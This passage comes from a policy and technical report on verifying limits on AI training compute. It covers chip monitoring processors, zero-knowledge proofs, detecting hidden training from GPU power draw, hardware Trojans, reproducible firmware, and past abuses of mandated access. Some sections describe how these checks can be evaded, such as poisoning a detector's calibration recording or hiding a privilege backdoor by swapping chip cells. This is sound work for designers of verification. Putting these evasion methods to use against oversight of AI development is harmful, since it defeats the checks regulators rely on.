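This design gives the inspector very little information but concentrates a lot of trust in one device, the guarantee processor. Because that processor has access to everything, a hidden function in it would be worse than one in an ordinary monitoring program. The designers want it to be fully open source and auditable, and rival states would also have to oversee its manufacture. They describe options for who sets the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of states. In one version, a chip stops working if it misses a regular firmware update, due every three months for instance, which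 in effect gives whoever signs the updates a kill switch.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The designers expect early versions to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. Every chip or small group of chips would need its own enclosure and processor, so the cost would grow with the number of chips, whereas a trusted cluster only has to be large enough for the sample.

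### Zero-knowledge proofs of computation

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof needs no sealed room, special chip or trusted manufacturer. The owner proves mathematically that a training step or an answer came from the committed model, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. In most current systems for large models, this works roughly as follows:

1. The owner converts the model's numbers to whole numbers and commits to them.
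2. The owner runs the calculation and records every intermediate value.
3. For matrix multiplications, which are most of the work, the owner proves that long sums are correct with a method called sumcheck. In each round, the inspector sends a random number and the owner replies with a short formula, which halves the problem. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.
4. For functions that are awkward to express as sums, the owner proves that every input and output appears in a table of correct pairs.
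5. The owner opens the commitments at a few random points to show that the proof used the committed numbers.

The obstacle is the computing time the owner needs to produce a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and these steps changed only a small add-on to it.

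At that ratio, proving the 90-day training run would take 21.6 billion chip-hours, or nearly 250 years on the same 10,000 chips, and cost about $43 billion. The actual figures for a full training run would probably be higher, because all the weights change at every step, whereas in fine-tuning the owner can commit to the main model once and reuse the commitment.

These proofs are slow partly because AI chips get their speed from handling short, approximate numbers, while many proof systems need exact arithmetic on 256-bit numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. One fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which is possible on an 80-gigabyte card only because the program handles one layer at a time. In Xia and colleagues' own measurements, a step on a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than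 a 40-gigabyte card has, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card.

Reported overhead differs widely between systems, and the hardware and settings vary too much for a strict ranking. The table uses figures that Xia and colleagues collected.

| System | What it proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A model with up to 13 billion parameters processed a text | Up to 0.39 seconds per token |
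| DeepProve | GPT-2 generated a text | Up to 174 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, generated a text | 53 tokens per second on one H100 |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| VFT | One fine-tuning step | 17 to 31 seconds |

Attestable's prover works on a larger model than zkLLM's and takes about a twentieth of the time per token. If other developers can match this, proofs of individual answers could soon be practical for ordinary services. Proofs of training are further behind. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is because training takes a long time, uses randomness frequently and consists of steps that depend on earlier ones.

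Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which presents the VFT system, reports that a laptop checked the final proof for a whole fine-tuning run in 181 milliseconds. A regulator could therefore check many proofs with little equipment, while the owners would do almost all the computation.

#### Proving the result instead of the process

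*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving how well a finished model performs. The auditor chooses a test and an acceptable range of scores. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the model on the texts and proves the model's score.

The time no longer depends on how long the training took. Proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

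This helps a developer prove that a model is good at something. It cannot enforce a limit on training, because two models with the same score may have been trained with very different amounts of computing. It is also weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since a developer could commit to a version trained to do badly on the test and use another in practice.

A zero-knowledge proof of one computation does not show that the owner's chips did nothing else. A regulator could instead use such a proof at the end of the accounting, after guarantee processors or enclaves have signed the total for each job. The owner would commit to the list of totals and prove that it includes every chip and no total above the limit. This proof would cover a few additions and comparisons instead of trillions of trillions of operations, and it would keep the individual totals secret. But it would be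 only as reliable as the hardware that signed the totals.

### Six layers, inside and outside the chip

Baker and colleagues think inspectors should combine several kinds of evidence, because each can fail. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle detect a violation by itself.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what ran | Flaws may be impossible to repair |
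| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, with re-running | Imprecise; needs a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

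Confidential computing belongs to the first layer. Baker and colleagues group the guarantee processor with network taps because it is separate from the AI chip. Re-running segments belongs with the analog sensors, which help show whether the declared jobs account for all the work.

Checks on the chip have access to the most information, since the chip handles the actual code and data. But the chip must then be both fast and secure, and a manufacturer under commercial pressure may prioritize speed. If the security features have a flaw that can't be fixed, the owner may need new chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

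Separate devices can be simpler, and engineers can add them to existing chips or replace them later. But they have to infer the computation from outside, so their results have wider margins of error. Baker and colleagues consider them most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm. The layers that rely on staff need hardly any new technology, but they become weaker as AI takes over the work of people who might reveal violations.

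Some outside checks restrict what chips can do, so there is less need to look at what they compute. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amount of data chips exchange when they train a model together. The inspector would need to see the cables, but wouldn't need to see any code. An owner could still train a smaller model inside one group, so the size of the group has to match the limit on training.

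*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a tap on all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. The owner would keep the original data and, when challenged, hand over randomly chosen records for replay in a private facility. If 0.1 percent of all records were misreported, checking 3,200 of them would have a 96 percent chance of revealing it. The design aims to stop an owner from getting the results of secret work out of the building, but it doesn't directly detect the work. Storing all the traffic would also create a large archive of customers' conversations, although the owner would hold it.

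#### Reading a GPU's electricity supply

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a sensor clamped to a power cable could reveal hidden training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one NVIDIA H200. A detector learned the patterns of the declared work (idling and running a finished model) and flagged anything different, without any examples of training.

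During the test day, the GPU switched to undeclared training 192 times, for between 5 seconds and 4 minutes each time. Kimpson left out four episodes that the recording cut short. The detector caught all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It also flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training that Kimpson disguised in other ways, such as by changing its timing or running it alongside permitted work. Earlier detectors that learned from examples of training did worse against some disguises. Kimpson cites one by Rahman and Tajdari whose detection rate fell from 98 to 43 percent.

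These results are encouraging, but the model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that only the most unusual 5 percent of the calibration recording exceeded it, which means a little training in that recording could raise the threshold sharply. When 18 five-second segments of training were mixed into a calibration recording of 340 segments, the detector no longer caught any of one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms and still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. The inspector therefore has to control what the chips do during calibration, which may require temporary access to the owner's machines.

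The sensor can't read weights or prompts, but a continuous recording shows when the owner trains, serves customers or does nothing. That history should stay on the site, with only the alarms going to the inspector. If each chip had its own alarm, with a false one every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A regulator enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ operations would not need to investigate each one, because a forbidden run would occupy at least 1,300 of those chips for the full 90 days. The regulator could wait for alarms that persist across hundreds of chips and ignore the small jobs that the rule was not meant to cover.

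## Testing a chip for hidden functions

The checks described so far all depend on chips that do what their maker says and nothing more. A buyer who fears a kill switch wants evidence that the chip has no hidden functions, and the seller has no simple way to provide it. When Chinese authorities questioned NVIDIA in 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, the company could deny the accusation, but no test results it could have published would have settled the question.

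### Why tests cannot prove that nothing is hidden

A test shows only what a chip does with the inputs the tester tried. Suppose a chip has a maintenance command that accepts a 128-bit number, and one secret value disables the chip. A tester who tried a billion values per second would need about 10²² years to try all 2¹²⁸. The trigger could also be a date, or an unusual sequence of ordinary calculations that no tester would think of. A clean result therefore shows only that any trigger is rare.

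A hidden function could also do something less obvious than shutting the chip down. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reported that attackers can compromise the hardware running a major AI model so that it gives users faulty and dangerous answers. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a demonstration with NVIDIA in which ordinary security tools did not detect such a compromise.

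Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits a hardware Trojan. The survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* considers attacks by the in-house design team, by outside companies that supply parts of the design, through the design software, and during fabrication, testing and distribution. Firmware gives attackers another opportunity because it can change after the sale. A buyer has to examine the design, firmware, manufacture and delivery separately, because even a perfect result at one stage doesn't rule out tampering at another. For example, a compromised factory can alter a sound design.

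### Reading the design

Engineers write most of a chip's design as code. Software then converts the code into a layout, a map of the circuits that the factory will make. If the supplier discloses the code, reviewers can look for circuits with no documented purpose. They can also use formal verification to prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. For example, they might prove that the device key can never reach an output. Formal verification gives much stronger assurance than testing, but it covers only the properties that someone thought to state.

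Reviewers increasingly use AI to look for backdoors. Antipov (2026), in *Аппаратные бэкдоры — ВСЁ* ("Hardware backdoors are finished"), reports that a tool called VeriChat finds hardware backdoors in seconds. The headline is too strong, because such a tool can search only the code that the supplier hands over. A dishonest designer can also disguise a backdoor as an ordinary mistake, so even a reviewer who finds it cannot tell whether it was deliberate.

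Some security designs are already public. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a small security chip. Google and several partners started it, and the non-profit lowRISC manages it. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022, is a similar design for a block that a manufacturer can build into a larger processor, such as a GPU. Both check firmware before it runs and protect the keys used for attestation. Competing companies share an interest in finding flaws in these designs.

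Such a core can open the monitoring functions to inspection while the rest of the chip stays secret. But the secret part could contain a kill switch, for instance in the circuits that control the power supply. Publishing a design also doesn't show that the finished chip contains it. Baker and colleagues write that research is unfinished on both developing thoroughly vetted open designs for these security functions and checking a scanned chip against its design code.

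### Rebuilding the firmware

Programmers write firmware as source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary, the string of ones and zeros that the chip runs. Owners normally receive only the binary, which is hard to read. If the firmware is reproducible, a reviewer can connect the two in three steps:

1. The supplier provides the source code, the exact compiler and all the settings.
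2. The reviewer builds the firmware on a clean computer.
3. The reviewer compares the result, byte for byte, with the firmware that the supplier distributes, leaving out the supplier's signature.

A match makes attestation more useful. An approved hash alone shows that the chip runs code the manufacturer accepts. After a successful rebuild, it also identifies the source code, which someone outside the company has read.

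Many compilers insert the date or a folder name into their output, so two builds of the same code can differ without any tampering. The supplier has to remove these variations before reviewers can treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering. A compromised compiler is a more serious problem, because it could add the same backdoor to both builds. Reviewers can reduce this risk by repeating the build with a compiler from another source. They also have to trust the hash that the chip reports, since a compromised chip could run one program and report the hash of another. The first instructions a chip runs are often built permanently into its circuits, so checking them means checking the hardware.

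Even if reviewers approve one version, the supplier could send a different one to a single customer. A public log makes this harder. The supplier adds the hash of every update to a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit without being noticed. The chip installs an update only if it comes with proof that its hash is on the list. The log combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole list. A proof for one update among a million therefore needs only about 20 hashes.

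The log's operator could still show one list to the customer and another to everyone else, so independent witnesses have to sign the latest hash of the whole log. The log also doesn't stop a harmful update from doing damage; it only makes the update visible. Somebody must rebuild and read each version, preferably before the chips install it, and this review delays urgent repairs.

### What Britain could learn about Huawei

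The longest public trial of this approach concerned telephone networks in Britain, where operators used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and the government wanted to manage the risk. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Huawei owned it, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its work programme. The NCSC's head chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

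The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury had equipment, source code and direct contact with Huawei's engineers, far more access than most buyers get, but it spent years trying to show that the code it read was the code running in British networks. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it in 2017. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2018) reported that one product could be rebuilt repeatedly by early 2018. No operator could install that version at the time because it depended on other software versions that the British networks did not use.

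The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) traced the difficulty to the way Huawei built its software. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, some compilers produced varying results, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The board called matching "impractical at any useful scale" under that process. A year later the centre had matched eight builds, but Huawei still treated each match as a special project. In 2020 Huawei again supplied eight builds that met the requirement, and it promised matching for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

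The centre's standard was also looser than the byte-for-byte comparison. It accepted a binary that was equivalent but not identical to Huawei's, as long as Huawei could easily explain the differences. This was realistic for such a messy process, but somebody had to judge each explanation.

#### What the centre could not certify

A match shows that reviewers have the right code, but the board warned in 2019 that it gives no assurance about the code's quality or security. In 2018 alone, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. When Huawei repaired one serious set of flaws in 2019, it added a command that switched off other protections. The NCSC believed that poor engineering, not Chinese state interference, had caused the defects. But an attacker can use an accidental flaw just as well as a deliberate one, and reviewers who keep finding accidental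 flaws cannot rule out that they have missed a deliberate one.

For these reasons the board would give only "limited assurance". In 2019, four operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and large updates changed much of the software, so the centre had to analyse each operator's version separately and repeat much of the work. Huawei said the versions came from a global product line, but the board had seen no evidence of this, so Britain could not rely on other countries' reviews.

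The gap in assurance was bigger for hardware. American sanctions in 2019 led Huawei to replace American components with parts from other designers. The centre expected to need much more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence, which could have limited how many products it reviewed. In July 2020, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products, partly because it doubted it could still provide enough assurance about them.

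The centre remained fairly independent, though it relied on Huawei's cooperation. In 2020, the centre received hardware late for six of its nine requests, but the board said this did not affect the centre's work. More seriously, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine that year. Public scrutiny has since declined. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had published no annual report since 2021. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government has now replaced the committee with internal arrangements.

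A regulator of AI chips could avoid the worst delays by making reproducible firmware a condition of sale. Britain asked for it after the equipment was already in its networks, and getting eight matched builds took eight years from the first attempt.

### Photographing a finished chip

A laboratory can check whether a factory altered a design by opening the chip and comparing it with the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested this method on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. Each generation has a nominal size in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.

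The researchers milled and etched away the back of each chip, then photographed its lowest layer with an electron microscope. That layer contains the standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Software matched the photographs to the layout. It searched for added cells by looking for electrical contacts where the layout showed only filler, and for replaced cells by comparing each cell with others that had the same label.

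The chips had already been made, so one team altered the design files instead, making ten small changes per chip. The other team had to find the differences without knowing their locations. This is a fair test of comparing a chip with its design files, but the first team placed its changes at random and didn't have to make a working Trojan.

| Chip | Cells | Area | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
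|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues' results do add up to 37 of 40. The false alarms total 517, which Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* rounds to 500. The slides describe six added and four replaced cells per chip, but their results table lists four added and six replaced. The table is probably right, because it reports three of the six replaced cells found on the 28 nm chip.

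That last result matters more than the overall detection rate of 92.5 percent. The team found all 16 added cells and every replaced cell on the three older chips, but only half of the six replaced cells on the newest. With a sample that small, the true detection rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. A single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on a 28 nm chip, and researchers at Ruhr University Bochum suggest that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and improved software would help.

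#### Changes that a microscope cannot see

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same photographs in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the contacts. This found all of the planted changes, with fewer false alarms than the earlier method on three of the four chips.

They also found that in all four generations, some pairs of cells with different functions look almost the same from the back, a problem that better software would not solve. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The 28 nm chip had five pairs whose contacts matched perfectly, the 40 and 90 nm chips had one each, and the closest pair on the 65 nm chip was nearly identical. The first study's random changes had not used these pairs, but a skilled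 attacker would.

To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the chip. A simple test of permissions would expose this backdoor because it is always on, and a backdoor that waited for a rare trigger would need many more changes. Still, the example shows that reading an open design may not reveal whether a factory has altered the chip.

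The remedy adds little to a chip's area or power use if designers apply it early. Leaving nine types of cell out of the 28 nm design increased the area by 0.013 percent and power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still use the banned cells, but they would look different from every cell that belonged there. A factory could also still change a circuit's behaviour by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon without moving any visible part, and detecting that requires more expensive imaging. Both studies also assume that the original layout is trustworthy, so imaging cannot detect a backdoor that the designer put there.

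### From one square millimetre to a GPU

These results carry over poorly to a current AI chip. NVIDIA's H100 covers 814 square millimetres and has 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. The 28 nm chip took 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres. At that rate, one microscope would need

36 / 0.962 × 814 ≈ 30,500 hours

or about three and a half years for a single H100. Faster microscopes would shorten this, but the H100's circuits are much denser than 28 nm, so each square millimetre needs more detailed pictures.

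The number of false alarms would grow too. The 28 nm chip produced about one for every 4,100 cells. At that rate, people would have to examine roughly 245,000 for a chip with a billion cells. Dorschel and colleagues' method would reduce the number, but the researchers expect cells to become harder to tell apart as chips get denser.

Imaging looks much more practical for a small, separate security chip. The chip could cover a few square millimetres and be made with an older process, such as 40 or 65 nm, which would be fast enough to sign a few messages a day. A laboratory could photograph all of it in days. This gives designers who want inspectors to be able to trust the monitoring component a reason to keep it out of the GPU, although a guarantee processor that reads all of the GPU's traffic might need a newer process to keep up.

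### How many chips to dismantle

This inspection destroys the chip, so a laboratory can examine only a sample, and the owner has to assume that the other chips are the same. Methods that leave the chip intact, such as X-ray imaging, currently either need a particle accelerator or show too little detail.

If someone has altered 1 percent of the chips, the sampling formula used earlier for training records gives the chance that a random sample of 50 contains at least one of them:

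1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

The inspector is therefore more likely to miss the alteration than to find it. Reaching 95 percent confidence again takes about 300 checks, which would destroy $9 million worth of chips at $30,000 each. These figures also hold only if the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens. If it recognises only half, as with the replaced cells at 28 nm, the chance of finding the alteration with 50 chips drops to about 22 percent.

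How useful a sample is depends on where the attack took place. If someone altered the masks, the stencils from which a factory prints its circuits, every chip made with them carries the change, and opening two or three is enough. If an attacker instead swapped five chips in a delivery of 10,000, a sample of 50 would have about a 2.5 percent chance of including one. As with training records, the inspector should choose the sample only after delivery.

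### Between the factory and the data centre

Even if a chip is made without hidden functions, someone could replace or modify it on the way to its owner. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) includes counterfeit chips among the threats that software security misses.

To detect tampering or substitution in transit, the supplier can ship the hardware in containers with numbered seals and send photographs of the seals separately. Each company that handles the shipment records when it received the hardware and when it passed it on, and an auditor compares the records. On arrival, the buyer checks the seals against the photographs and asks each chip for an attestation, which a counterfeit without a genuine device key cannot produce.

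Attestation does not show that the circuit board around the chip is unchanged, so an attacker could add a small component to the board and leave the GPU alone. Buyers can weigh or X-ray some boards and compare them with a trusted example, if they have one. Tamper-evident seals offer little protection against a government that can get replacement seals from the supplier. Reports of hidden trackers in shipments may also make buyers distrust an American company's seal.

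The usual supply chain makes sealing even harder. A server manufacturer has to open the GPU's packaging to install it, so the finished server needs a new seal and inspection. The server also has other processors with their own firmware, including a management controller that can usually restart the machine remotely. A buyer who inspects only the GPU could miss a simpler kill switch elsewhere in the server.

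### What disclosure costs the supplier

Suppliers reasonably object that inspection would give away their trade secrets. A GPU's design takes years of expensive work, and an inspector from a country with its own chip industry might pass it to a competitor. The supplier may also have no right to disclose the factory's cell library or parts of the design that it licenses from other companies. Access to the source code would help attackers look for flaws in chips already in use.

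One reply is escrow, in which the supplier deposits the design, source code and build tools with an independent body and publishes their hashes. Reviewers read the material there on computers with no outside connection, and take away only an agreed report. The Huawei centre came close to this. British security teams judged its new building secure enough for the work, and Huawei separately approved it to hold all of the company's source code. A large supplier can evidently accept such an arrangement when access to a market depends on it, although Huawei had the reassurance of owning the centre.

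Escrow does not settle who learns about flaws first. The Huawei centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was of national significance, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei until Britain had protected itself, as it did in 2019. A chipmaker would worry that an inspecting government might use the delay to attack other countries' chips. An agreement should therefore set a short deadline for telling the chipmaker.

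Several buyer states could instead share a laboratory. The supplier would disclose its secrets only once, and small states could afford a review they could not carry out alone. The Huawei centre employed 38 people at the end of 2018 to examine one company's products for one country. A shared laboratory would work only if every member received the same hardware and firmware, which Britain could not confirm for Huawei. The members would also have to trust one another's staff, which seems feasible for Malaysia and its neighbours but much less so for the United States and China.

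The supplier would reveal the least by publishing the design and firmware of only the monitoring component and keeping the rest of the GPU secret. Comparing photographs of the chip with its design need not reveal the whole design either. Puschner and colleagues published reduced design files for their chips, with anonymised labels, and other researchers could still check the cells against them. However, the laboratory would still have detailed photographs of the chip, from which a determined engineer could work out part of the design.

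An open monitoring component with reproducible firmware is probably the best place for most buyers to start. They could check what the component is designed to report and what commands it accepts, and imaging a sample would give them some evidence that the factory built it as published. These checks would not rule out a kill switch elsewhere in the GPU, so a supplier who advertises such a component should promise only that the monitoring function is open to inspection, not that the chip has no backdoors.

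## Keeping the monitoring channel from being turned against the owner

The strongest security objection to a monitoring mandate is that an access path built for a regulator also works for anyone who steals control of it or gains it through an election or a company takeover. Inspecting a chip can't rule this out, because it can show what the monitoring functions do but not who will control them in five years.

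*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argues against proposals to let the police read encrypted messages and locked phones. A company that must decrypt old messages on demand has to keep keys that a careful designer would delete after each conversation. It also has to add features that may interact with existing ones in unforeseen ways. These features are hard to test because the police use them in secret. Anyone who stole the access keys could read whatever the police could. Engineers would normally keep such keys offline or split them among several holders, but the police want answers too quickly for that.

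A chip that reports its location does not give anyone a key to its data, so the argument does not automatically apply to it. Four earlier cases help show which parts of the argument do apply.

### The Clipper chip

The US government announced the Clipper chip in April 1993, after learning that AT&T planned to sell a telephone encryption device that the police could not tap. AT&T agreed to use Clipper instead, and the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of the devices. The government did not mandate Clipper, which NIST (1994) described as available to the private sector "on a strictly voluntary basis". But the government had some leverage, because exporting other strong encryption required a special licence.

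*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains that the Clipper chip sent a 128-bit field for wiretappers with each encrypted call. The field contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, an encrypted copy of the call's 80-bit key, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to check that the field was valid. Two escrow agencies each held one share of the permanent key that could decrypt the copy. Investigators would obtain both shares, combine them and listen to the call.

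Blaze, then at AT&T, found in 1994 that the checksum was too short. A random field had a 1 in 2¹⁶ (65,536) chance of passing, and a user could have a chip test one field after another. After about 65,536 attempts, the user would have a field that the other chip accepted but a wiretapper couldn't use, and the call would still be encrypted.

This flaw let users shut the government out but did not let eavesdroppers in, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes location mandates, writes that it "allowed unauthorized access" through the backdoor. Blaze describes no theft of the escrowed keys, and a thief would have gained little, since only AT&T built a full product around the system. The government had given up on key escrow by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks it would have failed even without the flaw, because the key database was an attractive target and software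 was making encryption almost free.

Clipper is therefore weak evidence that outsiders take over access systems, but better evidence that a regulator can accept all the political damage of a backdoor and still not get reliable access. A location reply with a full digital signature avoids Clipper's mistake, because nobody can feasibly guess a valid signature.

### The Athens phone taps

Ericsson's telephone exchanges had a function that copied calls to a second line for police officers with a warrant. According to *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007), Vodafone Greece had not bought the wiretapping option, but a general software upgrade in early 2003 installed the function anyway, without the program that managed and recorded authorised taps. An auditor would normally compare that program's records with the taps running in the exchange and treat any extra tap as suspicious,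 but Vodafone had no such records.

In August 2004, intruders whom Prevelakis and Spinellis could not identify installed their own code in three exchanges and later in a fourth. They changed 29 of about 1,760 blocks of software so that the exchanges tapped calls without creating the usual records. They listened to about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. The code hid itself from the list of active programs, and the intruders could turn off the log by typing six spaces after certain ordinary commands.

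The taps were discovered by accident after the intruders updated their code in January 2005. The update interfered with text messages, which led Ericsson to investigate. Vodafone removed the code soon after Ericsson found it, which almost certainly warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. A Greek authority later fined Vodafone €76 million.

This case is the best support for the takeover argument because the intruders used an official function that the exchange's owner had not ordered and could not audit. With that much control over the exchange, they might have written a tapping function themselves, but the existing one saved them much of the work.

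### Dual_EC and Juniper

Encryption depends on random numbers, since anyone who can predict them can often work out the keys. Dual_EC is a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed and NIST adopted as a standard. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure on which a point multiplied by a whole number gives another point. If the generator's secret state is s, it outputs most of s × Q and uses s × P to calculate its next state. Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = d × Q. Then

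d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

Anyone who knows d can therefore compute the next state and all later outputs from a single output. There is no publicly known way to do this without d. In 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately designed the generator with this weakness.

Juniper Networks added Dual_EC to the software of its NetScreen network devices in October 2008, with its own choice of Q. The company told Congress that a customer had asked for Dual_EC, according to SecurityWeek. Employees told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to its use. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues found in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018) that other changes in the same release exposed the generator's raw output, which made the attack practical. Juniper has not explained how it chose Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether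 anyone knew the matching d.

In 2012, intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a point of their own. Bloomberg attributes this to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Juniper shipped the altered code in its official releases until December 2015. For more than three years, anyone who knew the new d could decrypt some of the private connections through Juniper's devices, which the US government also used. The output looked as random as before, so testing it could not have revealed the change.

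Abelson and colleagues were mainly worried about stolen keys, but Juniper's existing design let these intruders gain access by changing a public number, without stealing a key. Checkoway and colleagues point out that building such access from scratch would have required far more invasive changes, with a greater risk of discovery. The keys that determine whose firmware an AI chip will accept are similar public numbers.

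### Salt Typhoon

The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act requires American telephone companies to make court-ordered wiretaps possible. According to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025), a Chinese hacking campaign called Salt Typhoon reached the wiretap request systems of at least nine American telecom companies. In a joint statement, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the hackers stole customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers also copied information covered by court-ordered requests.

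This mandate created a target, but there is little evidence that it gave the hackers their way in. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reports that they often entered through old flaws in network equipment or with stolen login details, and reached the wiretap systems afterwards. Still, those systems may have shown China whom American investigators were watching. Mandated access has a poor security record more generally. According to Abelson and colleagues, the NSA found security problems in every telephone switch submitted for testing that was built to comply with wiretap rules.

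The government was slow to protect the access it had required. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government was warned four years ago about "perilous" weaknesses in telecom networks. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 law also obliges companies to protect sensitive phone data, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025). The commission has since rolled back its safeguards, and two senators have proposed a voluntary framework, according to *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A chip regulator should expect that the access it requires could also outlast the budget and political support for securing it.

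### What an attacker could take over

Suppose a chip's only monitoring function is to sign a random number from a landmark server and return it. The table compares what an attacker could do with this chip and with one that also slows down after a failed location check.

| What the attacker controls | Chip that only signs | Chip that also slows down after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark server | See network addresses and delays; report false results | Also slow down honest owners' chips |
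| One chip's device key | Fake that chip's location | The same |
| The regulator's records | Learn where chips are and which owners are under suspicion | The same |
| A flaw in the code that reads challenges | Possibly run other code on the same processor | Possibly reach the speed control directly |
| The firmware signing key | Install any function, including a kill switch | The same |

An attacker who took over the landmark would do far less damage than one who took over a wiretap system, because the landmark cannot control the signing-only chip or read its data. Salt Typhoon is a closer precedent for an attack on the regulator's records, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service even if each ping was harmless on its own.

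The most dangerous item in the table is the firmware signing key, which exists even without a mandate. Chips that accept any update signed by the manufacturer are already exposed to the kind of attack Juniper suffered. A mandate increases the risk because it adds code and gives governments a new reason to order changes to the firmware.

### Is a location check a backdoor?

NVIDIA argues that built-in kill switches and backdoors create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This is a good argument against remote control of chips, but it counts against location checks only if they include such control or will lead to it.

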